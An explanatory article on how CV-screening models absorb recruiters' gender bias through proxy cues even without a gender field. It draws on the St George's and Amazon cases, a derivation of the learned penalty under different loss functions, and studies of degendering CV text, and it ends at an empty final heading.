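# How CV Screening Models Learn Gender Bias from Human Scores Without Being Told Gender

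## What is a CV screening model trained to predict?

A CV screening model is a computer program that scores job applicants from their CVs so that an employer can decide whom to consider first. Developers usually train it on past applications and the scores or decisions people gave them, adjusting the program until its output resembles those human judgements. If those people marked women down, the program can reproduce the penalty even without a field for gender. Research datasets on this problem generally record gender only as male or female, so findings from them do not cover other applicants.

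Employers use this software because they receive so many applications. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average job posting attracts more than 100 candidates. It divides automated hiring into sourcing (finding candidates), screening (narrowing the pool), selection (interviews and offers) and evaluation of the people hired. CV scoring belongs mainly to the first two stages, but later records of who stayed and who did well can become training data for the next model.

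### From text to shortlist

When an applicant uploads a CV as a PDF, software first extracts the plain text. *conSultantBERT* (Lavi, Medentsiy and Graus, 2021), a study of job matching at the staffing company Randstad, lists the order of text blocks, tables and bullet points as common problems, and the content can range from work experience to hobbies. A pretrained language model, which has already learned general patterns of language from a large body of text, then converts the CV into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. BERT, the model Randstad started from, produces 768 numbers.

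A smaller network turns the embedding into a score. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys, 2026) tested one such design. The embedding of an applicant's short biography passes through two layers of artificial neurons and is then combined with structured facts such as education, experience and languages. Two more layers process the combination, and the result is a number between 0 and 1. The system sorts applicants by that number, and the recruiter starts at the top of the list.

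Some newer systems add a second pass. *ConFit v3* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses embeddings to find the 20 most promising CVs for a job, then has a large language model compare them in groups of four and reorder the list.

### Learning from past judgements

The scoring network begins with arbitrary weights (the adjustable numbers inside it), so its first scores are worthless. Supervised training improves them by example. Each example pairs a past CV, $x_i$, with a label, $y_i$, which is the score or decision that the CV received. The model with weights $\theta$ produces its own score, $f_\theta(x_i)$, and the training procedure changes the weights step by step to shrink the average gap between the two:

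$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| f_\theta(x_i) - y_i \right|$$

Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys train their scoring models to minimize this quantity, the mean absolute error. Training moves the model toward the target function, which is whatever rule links CVs to labels in the archive. The label is the only part of the formula that stands for an applicant's real ability.

Developers also choose which weights to train on the labels. If they freeze the encoder, the language model stays as released and training changes only the small network on top. This saves compute because each CV needs to be embedded only once. *An Efficient Long-Context Ranking Architecture With Calibrated LLM Distillation* (Jouanneau, Jouffroy and Palyart, 2026) describes this approach at Malt, a European freelancing marketplace, where the sentence encoder stays fixed while the layers that compare a freelancer's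 profile with a project brief are trained. Fine-tuning updates the language model as well, so the embeddings also come to reflect the labels.

Lavi and colleagues compared the two approaches on real recruiting data. Their main measure, the ROC-AUC, is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen match above a randomly chosen non-match. Guessing gives 0.5, and measuring the similarity between BERT's embeddings of a CV and a vacancy gave 0.53. A classifier trained on the same fixed embeddings reached 0.70, and the best fine-tuned version reached 0.85. Text similarity gave almost no indication of which applicants Randstad's consultants would pursue, so the system had to learn that from the consultants' past choices.

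### Scores, decisions and job performance

According to *Semantic Candidate-Job Matching* (2026), developers have trained matching models on recruiters' past actions, application outcomes, and labelled pairs of jobs and CVs. These sources record different things, and the choice between them can affect how large a gender gap the model learns.

A recruiter's score is a grade on a scale, given after reading the CV. It captures small differences between applicants, and it is also the most direct record of the recruiter's opinion, including any prejudice.

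Callback and hiring decisions are cruder labels but easier to get, because they accumulate in the ordinary course of business. Using data from Randstad, Lavi and colleagues counted any contact between a consultant and a job seeker, from a phone call to a job offer, as a positive label, and a rejection after a look at the profile as a negative one. This produced 126,679 positive and 109,724 negative pairs, and they added 38,004 random pairs that they assumed to be mismatches. A positive label here means only that a consultant got in touch, which doesn't show that the person could do the job. Yu and colleagues describe their own accept-or-reject labels as often "noisy/subjective", and such labels exist for fewer than 0.05% of the possible pairs of CV and job. When they inspected the cases that were hardest for their model, they found that many contained CVs that looked stronger than the accepted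 one. They think these candidates had probably never applied for the job.

A model can instead be trained to predict job performance after hiring, but Fabris and colleagues find that the two usual measures, supervisors' ratings and length of stay, can both carry gender bias. Stereotypes about competence can lower women's ratings. Women are also among the groups more likely to face discrimination and harassment at work, which can shorten their stay, and a model trained to favour long tenure may then give lower scores to applicants who resemble them. Performance labels also exist only for the people the employer hired.

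Some developers avoid human labels. Jouanneau and colleagues judged Malt's historical data too sparse, noisy and biased, so they had a large language model grade freelancers against projects and trained a smaller model to reproduce the grades. They acknowledge that such methods can import biases from the larger model's training. Yu and colleagues trained their model on example rankings written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, but kept only those that ranked the CV accepted by the employer first, so the human decision remained the standard.

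### An accurate CV with a biased label

Suppose Maria and Peter apply for the same analyst job. They have the same degree, six years of comparable experience, equally good references and the same languages, and both CVs are accurate. A score computed from these competencies alone, the unbiased score $T^U$, would be 0.80 for each. The recruiter, who tends to score women slightly lower, gives them gender-biased scores, $T^G$, of 0.80 for Peter and 0.70 for Maria.

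The error is in the recruiter's scores, so an auditor who verified the degrees and called the referees would find nothing wrong. If the employer interviews everyone who scores 0.75 or above, a small markdown gets Maria rejected while Peter is interviewed, and the archive may keep only those two outcomes. A model trained on the recruiter's scores would be right to give both applicants 0.80, but the training procedure would count that as an error of 0.10 on Maria.

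This is labelling bias, which differs from having too few women in the data. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) defines labelling bias as a probability $\nu$ that each positive example from the disadvantaged group is labelled negative, and under-representation bias as missing examples from that group. If $\nu$ is 0.2, about 20 of every 100 qualified women in the archive will be wrongly labelled as rejections, and collecting more CVs judged by the same people will not change that proportion.

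A shortage of women in the archive has a different effect. If their CVs are few but correctly labelled, the model has less data on women and may make more mistakes about them, but the labels don't bias those mistakes toward lower scores. But if mainly the successful women are missing, the women left in the archive look weaker as a group than the women who actually applied. An archive can have all of these faults at once, and the language model may add stereotypes it learned from its pretraining data.

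### St George's and Amazon

St George's Hospital Medical School in London was an early user of software that imitated biased selectors. In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, the school's vice-dean and an admissions assessor, studied how he and his colleagues sifted written applications and wrote a program to do the same. *A Blot on the Profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), an article in the *British Medical Journal*, reports that he modified the program until, by 1979, its results had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 it was doing all the initial selection.

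In December 1986 two senior lecturers, Aggrey Burke and Joe Collier, reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, which found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. Each year, as many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants may have been denied an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. Lowry and Macpherson stress that the program only reproduced bias already present in the school's selection process.

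Sex was an explicit input. Collier (2020), in *A Racist Episode – A Necessary Reminder*, recalls seeing questions about gender and ethnicity on the screen as an administrator entered applications. He asked to have one candidate entered as male and Caucasian, and the score was 19. When the same candidate was entered as female and non-Caucasian, the score was 37, and the higher number meant rejection. IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI* reports the commission's figures for the penalties as 15 points for a non-European name and 3 points, on average, for being a woman. These add up to 18 points, which matches the difference between the two scores Collier remembers.

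The program took account of race less directly than gender, because the national application form did not record race and the program's users had to rely on surname and place of birth. For gender, then, St George's is evidence that software can reproduce the prejudice of past selectors, but not that a program can infer gender without being given it. Franglen also worked out the program's rules by study and adjustment, whereas a modern model fits its rules to the data. The way the school judged the program is still relevant to modern models. Administrators took its close agreement with the panel as proof that it could replace the panel, but a program that agrees with biased gradings partly reproduces their bias. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys give the same warning about their own error measure, which tracks how closely predictions match biased labels, not whether they are correct.

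Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool is closer to the modern problem, though much less is publicly known about it. The Reuters report *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) drew on five anonymous sources familiar with the project. From 2014, a team in Edinburgh built 500 models for particular job functions and locations, and trained them to recognise about 50,000 terms from past applicants' CVs. The tool rated candidates from one to five stars. By 2015, Amazon had realised that the ratings for software developers and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral.

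According to Dastin's sources, the system penalised CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and marked down graduates of two all-women's colleges. One source said that it favoured verbs more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral to the terms it had found, but could not rule out that they would discriminate in other ways. It had disbanded the team by early 2017, partly because of the bias and partly because the tool often recommended unqualified people, with results that were close to random. Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

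All of this comes from journalism, and no model or data has been published. Dastin reports that the models learned from ten years of CVs, mostly from men, but doesn't say which outcome the developers trained them to predict. If the label was a past hiring decision, the models may have learned recruiters' prejudice from it. If the models mainly rewarded resemblance to earlier applicants, the shortage of women could have produced the same penalties even if no recruiter had marked a woman down.

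## Why does the model learn a gender penalty when it is given no gender field?

If a recruiter scores women lower, a model trained on those scores will predict them more accurately by scoring women lower too. It can do this without a gender field whenever something in the CV correlates with gender. We can calculate how large a penalty the model should learn and which applicants it falls on.

### The best prediction when gender is missing

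Let $m$ be an applicant's merit, the score that their competencies deserve. The recruiter gives every man $m$ and every woman $m - d$, where $d$ is a fixed penalty. Maria and Peter both had an $m$ of 0.80, and $d$ was 0.10. Assume for now that the CV fully shows merit, and that its other contents, such as hobbies, have no bearing on merit.

The model sees the text of a CV but not the applicant's gender. Let $p$ be the probability, given that text, that the applicant is a woman. Among past applicants with the same text, a share $p$ have the label $m - d$ and the rest have the label $m$. If training minimises the squared error, the average of $(f - y)^2$, the best single prediction for all of them is the mean of their labels:

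$$f = p\,(m - d) + (1 - p)\,m = m - d\,p$$

The model therefore deducts the recruiter's penalty, $d$, multiplied by the probability $p$ that the applicant is a woman. If the text reveals the applicant's gender, $p$ is 0 or 1 and the model reproduces the recruiter's scores exactly. If the text contains no hint, $p$ is the same for everyone and so is the deduction. Training only searches for the scores with the smallest error, which equal $m - dp$, where $m$ is the score before the penalty. It never calculates $p$ itself.

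Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022) give the general version of this result in *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing*. European law bars insurers from using gender to set prices. If an insurer drops gender from its model, each customer's price becomes an average of the prices for a man and a woman with the same other characteristics, weighted by how likely a customer with those characteristics is to be a man or a woman. They call this proxy discrimination and note that complex models often do it implicitly during fitting.

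### How much of the penalty survives

The average gap between equally qualified men and women is $d$ times the difference between women's average $p$ and men's average $p$. Let $\pi$ be the share of women among the applicants, which is also the average of $p$ over all CVs. A CV with probability $p$ counts toward the women's average with weight $p$ and toward the men's with weight $1 - p$, so that:

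$$\text{gap} = d\left(\frac{E[p^2]}{\pi} - \frac{E[p(1-p)]}{1-\pi}\right) = d\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{\pi(1-\pi)}$$

Here $E$ is the average over all CVs and $\mathrm{Var}(p)$ is the variance of $p$, which measures how much $p$ differs between CVs. The fraction is 0 if every CV has the same $p$, and 1 if every CV reveals the applicant's gender with certainty.

Medical statisticians use the same identity. *Visualizing a marker's degrees of necessity and of sufficiency* (Gleiss, 2025) applies it to 578 Covid-19 patients. A model given only their ages predicted an average risk of death of 33% for the patients who died and 12% for those who survived. For a calibrated model, one whose predicted probabilities match the actual frequencies, that difference equals the variance of the predictions divided by $P(1-P)$, where $P$ is the overall death rate. In the CV example, the predicted outcome is being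 a woman instead of dying.

The formula becomes simpler if half the applicants are women and the CV contains a single cue, such as a hobby, that is either female-coded (more common among women) or male-coded. Suppose the cue matches the applicant's gender with probability $q$. Then $p$ is $q$ for a female-coded CV and $1 - q$ for a male-coded one, the variance is $(q - \tfrac{1}{2})^2$, and

$$\text{gap} = d\,(2q - 1)^2$$

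Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys provide two realistic values for $q$. Their classifier identified gender from BERT embeddings with 99% accuracy for original biographies and 77% after names, pronouns and titles were removed. With $d = 0.10$, the gap is 0.096 at $q = 0.99$ and 0.029 at $q = 0.77$, so 29% of the recruiter's penalty remains even when the cue is wrong 23% of the time.

The square appears because errors in the cue reduce the gap twice. In the training data, men wrote 23% of the female-coded CVs, and because their labels were not reduced, the difference between the two deductions shrinks from 0.10 to 0.054. When the model scores new applicants, it applies the larger deduction to 77% of women and 23% of men, which multiplies the difference by 0.54 again.

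Real CVs contain many cues of different strengths, so a gender classifier's accuracy does not determine the size of the gap. A classifier could also reach 77% accuracy if 54% of CVs revealed the applicant's gender and the other 46% contained no hint of it. The gap would then be 0.054. If half the applicants are women and 77% is the best accuracy anyone could achieve from the text, the gap under squared error is between 0.029 and 0.054.

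### Applicants whose CVs are atypical for their gender

At $q = 0.77$, the model scores a CV with the female-coded cue 0.077 below its merit and a CV with the male-coded cue 0.023 below, whatever the applicant's gender. Applicants with a merit of 0.80 therefore score either 0.723 or 0.777. If Maria's CV is female-coded, she falls below the cutoff of 0.75, as she did with the recruiter. For applicants with this merit whose cue doesn't match their gender, the model reverses the recruiter's decision, so a woman with a male-coded CV gets an interview and a man with a female-coded CV doesn't. Even Peter, with a male-coded CV, scores slightly below his merit, because women wrote 23% of the male-coded CVs.

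On average, the model deducts 0.065 from women's scores and 0.035 from men's. The mean deduction over all applicants is 0.05, the same as in the recruiter's scores, but the recruiter penalized only women.

A small average gap can have a large effect at a cutoff. Among applicants with a merit of 0.80, the model selects 77% of the men and 23% of the women, although their average scores differ by only 0.029. With a cutoff of 0.75, the cue determines the outcome for all applicants whose merit is between about 0.773 and 0.827, and for no one else.

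*Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) found a similar effect in an algorithm meant to help women. In its simulated hiring data, men averaged 11 years of experience and women 5. The algorithm had to bring the hiring rates of men and women close together, but could not use gender when it scored an applicant. It met the target by giving credit for long hair, which helped some long-haired men and led to the rejection of some short-haired women who would otherwise have been hired. The distortion came from a fairness constraint, while in CV scoring it comes from biased labels, but both models treat people according to how closely they resemble the typical woman in the data.

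### Squared error and absolute error

The deduction of $dp$ depends on the loss function, the measure of error that training minimises. Gneiting (2009) explains in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* that the mean minimises squared error and the median minimises absolute error, so the two measures can favour very different predictions. In Gneiting's simulation of a volatile asset price, a "pessimist" who always predicted 0.05 had a much larger squared error than a forecaster who knew the true mean each day (7.61 against 5.07), but a slightly smaller absolute error (0.96 against 0.97).

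At $q = 0.77$, 77% of female-coded CVs with a merit of 0.80 have the label 0.70, and 23% have the label 0.80. The median label is 0.70, so a model trained on absolute error deducts the full penalty from all of them. Most male-coded CVs with the same merit have the label 0.80, so the model deducts nothing from them. With this loss, the cue's mistakes reduce the gap only once, when the model scores new applicants, so the gap is $d(2q - 1)$, or 0.054.

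| Loss function | Cue accuracy $q$ | Deduction, female-coded CV | Deduction, male-coded CV | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.99 | 0.099 | 0.001 | 0.096 |
| Squared error | 0.77 | 0.077 | 0.023 | 0.029 |
| Absolute error | 0.99 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.098 |
| Absolute error | 0.77 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.054 |

The figures for absolute error assume that recruiters give almost identical scores to applicants of equal merit and the same gender. If their scores vary more, the two clusters of labels overlap and the median moves toward the mean. With normally distributed noise whose standard deviation equals the penalty, the gap at $q = 0.77$ falls from 0.054 to 0.031, which is close to the figure for squared error.

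Absolute error can also erase a penalty, because the median depends on what most labels show. If women make up only 20% of applicants and the cue still matches gender 77% of the time, a female-coded CV has a 46% chance of belonging to a woman, so most labels on such CVs contain no penalty. With little noise, a model trained on absolute error then learns no gap, while squared error gives a gap of 0.021. The same can happen in a balanced pool if half the recruiters deduct 0.20 from women and the other half deduct nothing. The average penalty is still 0.10, and squared error produces a gap of 0.029, but only 38.5% of female-coded CVs have a reduced label, which is too few to bring the median down to the penalized score.

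Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys train their CV scoring models on absolute error, while Peña, Fierrez and colleagues train theirs on root mean squared error in *Addressing Bias in LLMs* (2025). Root mean squared error has the same best predictions as squared error, so differences between the gender gaps in the two studies may reflect the loss function as well as the language model. When the labels are decisions to accept or reject, developers usually train on cross-entropy, a loss that rewards accurate probabilities. The best prediction under this loss is the share of similar past applicants whom the employer accepted. This share is a mean, so the squared-error result also applies here, with $d$ as the reduction in a woman's chance of acceptance.

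### When the assumptions fail

Real CVs show only part of a candidate's merit. If the hidden part is unrelated to gender, it makes the scores harder to predict but leaves the expected gap unchanged. But the women in an archive may be stronger or weaker than the men in ways that their CVs don't show. Suppose they are better by 0.04 on average, perhaps because only very capable women applied, and the recruiter sees this in an interview and raises their scores to match before deducting 0.10. A model trained with squared error then learns a deduction of $0.06p$ instead of $0.10p$. A recruiter who deducted only 0.06 from women whose hidden merit equalled the men's would produce the same average pattern, so the CVs and average scores alone are not enough to distinguish the two cases.

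A cue can also contain real information about skill. Suppose the female-coded cue is leading a women's coding society, and the experience adds 0.03 to an applicant's merit that nothing else in the CV records. At $q = 0.77$, the model adds this 0.03 to the scores of female-coded CVs but deducts 0.054 more from them than from male-coded ones, so a real strength lowers the score by 0.024. If the experience added 0.08 to merit, the cue would raise the score by 0.026, about a third of what it should. An auditor who looked only for cues with negative effects would then miss the bias. Deleting the cue would remove this penalty, but the score would no longer reflect the experience.

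Competencies can also reveal gender, for instance if women in the archive more often have breaks in employment. The prediction is still $m - dp$, with $p$ based on the whole text. But the share of women and the spread of $p$ may then differ between levels of merit, so the gap formula applies separately at each level.

The recruiter may not penalise all women equally. If the penalty varies for reasons unrelated to the text, the average penalty takes the place of $d$ under squared error. If the recruiter marks down only mothers, the model's penalty depends on the probability that the applicant is a mother, so women whose CVs show no sign of children largely avoid it. The recruiter may also react to the cue itself and deduct 0.10 from anyone who mentions a women's society. The text then fully determines the penalty, so the model can copy it exactly for both men and women. In this case, the average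 gap at $q = 0.77$ is 0.054, even under squared error.

### How training finds the cue

Suppose gradient descent, which adjusts the weights step by step, has already fitted the competencies, so that the model gives everyone with merit $m$ a score of $m - 0.05$, the average label at that level. The remaining errors depend entirely on gender, since each man's label is 0.05 above the prediction and each woman's is 0.05 below it.

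The model has no gender field, but it can use the cue to reduce these errors. Labels average 0.027 below the prediction for female-coded CVs and 0.027 above it for male-coded CVs, so lowering the scores of female-coded CVs and raising the others reduces the loss. In a model with a single weight for the cue and a step size of 0.1, each update moves the weight a fifth of the remaining distance to its final value, and ten updates cover 89% of the distance. The weight settles when the average error is zero for both kinds of CV, with a deduction of 0.077 for female-coded CVs and 0.023 for male-coded CVs.

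At that point the cue has removed 29% of the squared error that came from gender, and 29% of the penalty remains in the score gap between equally qualified men and women. These two shares are always equal under squared error, because both are $\mathrm{Var}(p)/\pi(1-\pi)$. Every improvement in predicting the recruiter's penalty from the text therefore widens that gap.

The model does not need a large archive to learn the penalty. With 1,000 CVs and scores that vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.10, the difference of 0.054 between female-coded and male-coded CVs would be about eight times its standard error. In a language model, the gender cue is spread over many of the numbers in the embedding, so training adjusts many weights slightly instead of one weight a lot.

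The model does not necessarily learn to use competencies before gender cues. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) shows that deep linear networks, which are simplified neural networks, learn an input's relationship to the output sooner when that relationship is stronger. Competencies explain most of the variation in the scores, so by this result the model would learn a weaker gender cue later. But *Complexity Matters* (2024) finds that a network can learn a misleading feature first if it is simpler than the relevant one. The network then learns the relevant feature more slowly, and the misleading one persists afterwards. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves, for a simplified model of training, that a misleading feature can dominate early training. According to *Bias in Motion* (2024), bias can also rise and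 fall over several phases of training, and a network may forget features it learned earlier.

A model that stops training early may therefore have a larger or smaller gap than the formula predicts. More training will not remove the gap, however. Once a model has learned to measure merit properly, it can in principle do without a cue that only duplicates information about merit. But a gender cue in a biased archive still helps the model predict the recruiter's scores, because even perfect knowledge of merit does not account for the recruiter's penalty.

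A model can learn a gender penalty from a number in the embedding that tends to be higher for women's CVs, even if nobody intends discrimination and the model has no concept of gender. Training can also strengthen this signal. In *Human-Centric Multimodal Machine Learning*, Peña, Serna and colleagues (2023) trained separate classifiers to identify gender from the internal features of CV-scoring networks. The best classifier was right 65% of the time when the network had learned from unbiased scores, and 89.5% of the time when it had learned from gender-biased scores with the same inputs.

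### Two necessary conditions

*Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening* (Parasurama and Sedoc, 2021) names two "necessary conditions" for a biased screening system. The hiring data must be biased, and the model must be able to tell men's and women's CVs apart. In the formula, the first condition means that the penalty $d$ is above zero, and the second means that the probability $p$ varies between CVs. Hiring data also counts as biased if the records missing from it are mainly those of successful women.

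If the labels are unbiased, $d$ is 0 and the prediction is $m$, however clearly the CV reveals gender. Lindholm and colleagues construct such an example for insurance. One input has a correlation of 0.9 with the protected characteristic, but expected claims depend only on another input. The best price is the same whether or not the insurer knows the protected characteristic, so there is no proxy discrimination. Average prices still differ between groups because the input that determines claims is also slightly correlated with the characteristic. Likewise, unbiased labels remove the gap between equally qualified men and women, but men's and women's average scores can still differ if their competencies do.

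If gender cannot be inferred from the text, $p$ equals $\pi$ for everyone and the model deducts $d\pi$ from every score. With $d = 0.10$ and equal numbers of men and women, everyone loses 0.05. The ranking is the same as under unbiased scores, but an employer with a fixed cutoff would interview fewer people. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017) proves a related causal result, that a model cannot discriminate through a proxy that has no direct or indirect influence on the features the model uses.

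Peña, Serna and colleagues (2020), in *Bias in Multimodal AI*, trained four networks to score synthetic CVs, removing each condition in turn. They measured the difference between men's and women's scores by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. The divergence was close to zero for a network that received gender as an input but learned from unbiased scores, and for one that learned from biased scores but had no information about gender. It was 0.452 for the network that had both biased scores and a gender field.

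The fourth network learned from biased scores and received no gender field, but its inputs included an embedding of the applicant's photograph from a face-recognition model. The divergence was 0.171. Nobody had trained the face-recognition model to identify gender, but its embeddings contained enough information for the scoring network to reproduce part of the penalty. The errors on biased scores are consistent with this. They were largest for the network without gender information, smaller for the one with photographs, and smallest for the one with a gender field.

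How well a model can infer gender depends on the whole text, so deleting one cue may achieve less than expected. Suppose a CV contains two cues that each match the applicant's gender 77% of the time and make independent mistakes. When both are female-coded, the probability that the applicant is a woman is 92%. With both cues in the text, the average gap under squared error is 0.045. Deleting one reduces the gap to 0.029, about two-thirds of its original size.

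## Which parts of a CV's text reveal gender?

The explicit gender cues in a CV are first names, pronouns, titles and words such as "mother". Any other content that correlates with gender is an implicit cue, or proxy. A screening model can use both kinds in the same way, because each changes the probability that the applicant is a woman. An employer can delete most explicit cues by working through a list, but implicit cues are harder to remove because nobody has a complete list of them.

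Parasurama and Sedoc looked for both in 709,000 CVs sent to eight US IT firms. They trained classifiers to predict applicants' self-reported gender, then estimated how much each word changed the prediction. The words below are ordered from the most explicit cues to the least. They come from the strongest classifier, which used CVs after the researchers had tried to delete names, gendered words and hobbies.

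| Cue | Words that pointed to women | Words that pointed to men | Relevance to a job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns and family words | mom, lady | his, brother | None |
| Gendered job words | actress | none in the top 20 | The job may matter, but its gendered ending does not |
| Colleges and societies | wellesley, omega, zeta | eagle, scout, chi, tau | Sometimes |
| Hobbies and interests | ballet, skincare | intramural, fantasy, cars | Rarely |
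| Field of work | receptionist, preschool, pediatric | forklift, sergeant, mechanical | Often |
| Verbs | greeted, organized, volunteered | founded, competed, overhauled | Partly |
| Adverbs | diligently, carefully, promptly | aggressively, technically, routinely | Little |

Some of these words remained because the deletion list was incomplete. It contained "he", "she", "her" and "him" but not "his", and "mother" and "father" but not "mom" or "brother". It also contained "fraternity" and "sorority", the words for American student societies that usually admit only men or only women. But the Greek letters in these societies' names stayed in the text, so the classifier could still learn to associate "tau" with men and "zeta" with women.

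Readers need some background knowledge to recognise other words as signs of gender. Eagle Scout is the top rank in an American scouting organisation that for most of its history admitted only boys. Wellesley is a women's college, like the two whose graduates Amazon's tool marked down. The two words that pointed most strongly to women were "hopper" and "grace", probably because of the Grace Hopper Celebration, a conference for women in computing. A classifier can learn such a cue from its correlation with gender alone, even though a human reader might miss it.

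The verbs and adverbs fit stereotypes only in part. "Collaboratively" pointed to women, but so did "independently", while "collectively" pointed to men. "Executed" and "captured", the verbs that Amazon's tool reportedly favoured, are not among the 20 verbs that pointed most strongly to men. The words that reveal gender therefore vary from one set of CVs to another, so an employer can't rely on a list of words that caused problems elsewhere.

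Wording can also matter when a system compares CVs with job advertisements. Parasurama and Sedoc note that advertisements contain gendered language too, so a system that looks for similar text may match men's CVs to advertisements written in masculine language. This could happen even if no recruiter had scored a woman unfairly.

### Removing the cues one at a time

Men and women often work in different occupations, so a classifier could guess gender from skills and past jobs alone. But applicants for the same job tend to have similar backgrounds, so such a classifier would reveal little about screening. Parasurama and Sedoc therefore paired each man's CV with a woman's where possible. Both applicants in a pair had the same level of degree in the same field, and their experience differed by no more than two years.

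Their skills also had to be similar. The researchers used a dictionary to find skills, job titles and other job-related keywords in each CV, and averaged the embeddings of those words. They kept a pair only if the cosine similarity between the two averages was at least 0.7, where 1 means they point in the same direction. This left 174,000 men and 174,000 women.

They measured gender leakage by AUROC, another name for ROC-AUC. Here it is the probability that a classifier rates a randomly chosen man's CV as more likely to be a man's than a randomly chosen woman's CV, so 0.5 again means guessing. They also calculated it among the applicants for each job posting and averaged the results.

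| CVs | Text removed | Classifier | AUROC | AUROC within the same job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Nothing | Word counts | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Matched | Nothing | Word counts | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Matched | Names, emails and web links | Word counts | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Matched | Also gendered words | Word counts | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Matched | Also hobbies | Word counts | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Matched | Same as the row above | BigBird (transformer) | 0.82 | 0.80 |
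| Matched | Same as the row above | Averaged word embeddings | 0.68 | 0.65 |

Matching lowered the AUROC by only 0.03, so differences in occupation explain little of the leakage in this sample. But all eight firms were in IT, and field of work would probably reveal much more about gender in a pool that included nurses and mechanics.

The drop after removing names and contact details was only 0.07, even though a first name alone often reveals the applicant's gender. A classifier based on word counts has to learn each name separately, and its training data probably included too few examples of the rarer ones. The drop therefore measures how well this classifier used names, and a model that had already learned which names are common among women could show a larger drop.

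Deleting hobbies made almost no difference, but hobbies may still reveal gender. The researchers took their list of hobbies from Wikipedia, and "ballet" was still in the text after the deletion. They also removed hobbies last, and the remaining cues, such as a women's college, could reveal gender even with the hobbies gone.

### Why a transformer recovers more

The first classifier represents a CV as a count of its words, with more weight on words that are rare across the collection. It then adds up the evidence from each word. It does not use word order, so "gamma" counts the same in "gamma distribution", a statistics term, as in the name of a sorority.

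BigBird is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind BERT and today's large language models. It represents each word in the context of the words around it, so it can treat the two uses of "gamma" differently. It can also learn from combinations of words and writing style, and its earlier training on general text helps it recognise a rare word as similar to a common one. The computation BigBird needs grows in proportion to the text's length, whereas BERT's grows with the square of the length, which makes BERT impractical for long CVs.

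On the same stripped text, BigBird raised the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.82. Parasurama and Sedoc attribute the improvement to meaning, context and writing style but did not test these separately. Both classifiers could use leftover explicit words such as "his", so those words can't explain the whole difference. The researchers also didn't run BigBird on the complete CVs, so they couldn't measure how much the deletions reduced leakage to a transformer.

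We can use these figures to estimate how much of a recruiter's gender penalty a model would learn. We assume that the CVs' evidence about gender, expressed as log-odds, is normally distributed for women and for men, with different means but the same variance, and that each classifier extracts all the evidence its method allows. A model trained with squared error on the recruiter's biased scores would then retain about 19% of the penalty at an AUROC of 0.75 and 31% at 0.82. An employer who checked the CVs only with word counts would underestimate how much of the penalty a transformer could learn.

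Under the same assumptions, an AUROC of 0.82 corresponds to correctly guessing the gender of about 74% of applicants. That is close to the 77% accuracy that Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys found for biographies without names, pronouns and titles.

Averaged word embeddings revealed less about gender, with an AUROC of 0.68, because averaging discards word order and blends the individual words. Parasurama and Sedoc also tried embeddings from which other researchers had removed the direction that best separates male from female words, but the AUROC fell only to 0.67. That method addresses stereotypes such as the association of "programmer" with men, but a scoring model can still use hobbies and writing style to reproduce a recruiter's bias.

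### Deleting up to 40,000 features

Parasurama and Sedoc next ranked words and other text features by how strongly they affected BigBird's predictions, then deleted more and more of them from the test CVs. Removing the top 100 lowered the AUROC by just 0.01. The striking words in the first table are only a small part of the signal, and most of it is spread thinly over thousands of ordinary words.

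| Features deleted | AUROC | AUROC within the same job |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| 5,000 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| 10,000 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| 20,000 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| 40,000 | 0.54 | 0.52 |

To measure how the deletions affected screening, the researchers trained a second BigBird model to predict whether an applicant received a callback, using the CV and the job's main details, such as company, location and required skills. The model predicted callbacks as well as before until roughly 10,000 deletions had lowered the gender AUROC to about 0.7. Further deletions made its predictions worse, and by the time gender was almost completely hidden, the model was useless for screening.

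The researchers trained the gender classifier on CVs with all these features in place and did not retrain it after each deletion, which probably makes the remaining leakage look smaller than it is. Suppose a classifier relies on "sergeant" and ignores "platoon" because the two words usually appear together. After "sergeant" is deleted, that classifier still ignores "platoon", but a new one trained on the stripped CVs would learn to use it. An employer's screening model trained on stripped CVs could learn such remaining cues too, so an AUROC of 0.54 after 40,000 deletions does not show that the model would be unable to infer gender.

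The researchers also tested the callback model on CVs with far more gaps than those it had learned from. Its decline may therefore overstate how much deletion harms screening, because a model trained on stripped CVs might make better use of the remaining text. Retraining could change both curves, so the point at which hiding gender starts to hurt screening is uncertain.

Callbacks are also an imperfect measure of which words are worth keeping. If the firms' recruiters favoured men, some words helped to predict callbacks only because they revealed gender, and removing them would make the model worse at predicting callbacks but no worse at judging applicants. Parasurama and Sedoc measured how well models could identify gender and predict callbacks, but did not report a gap in callbacks between equally qualified men and women.

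### Biographies and recommendation letters

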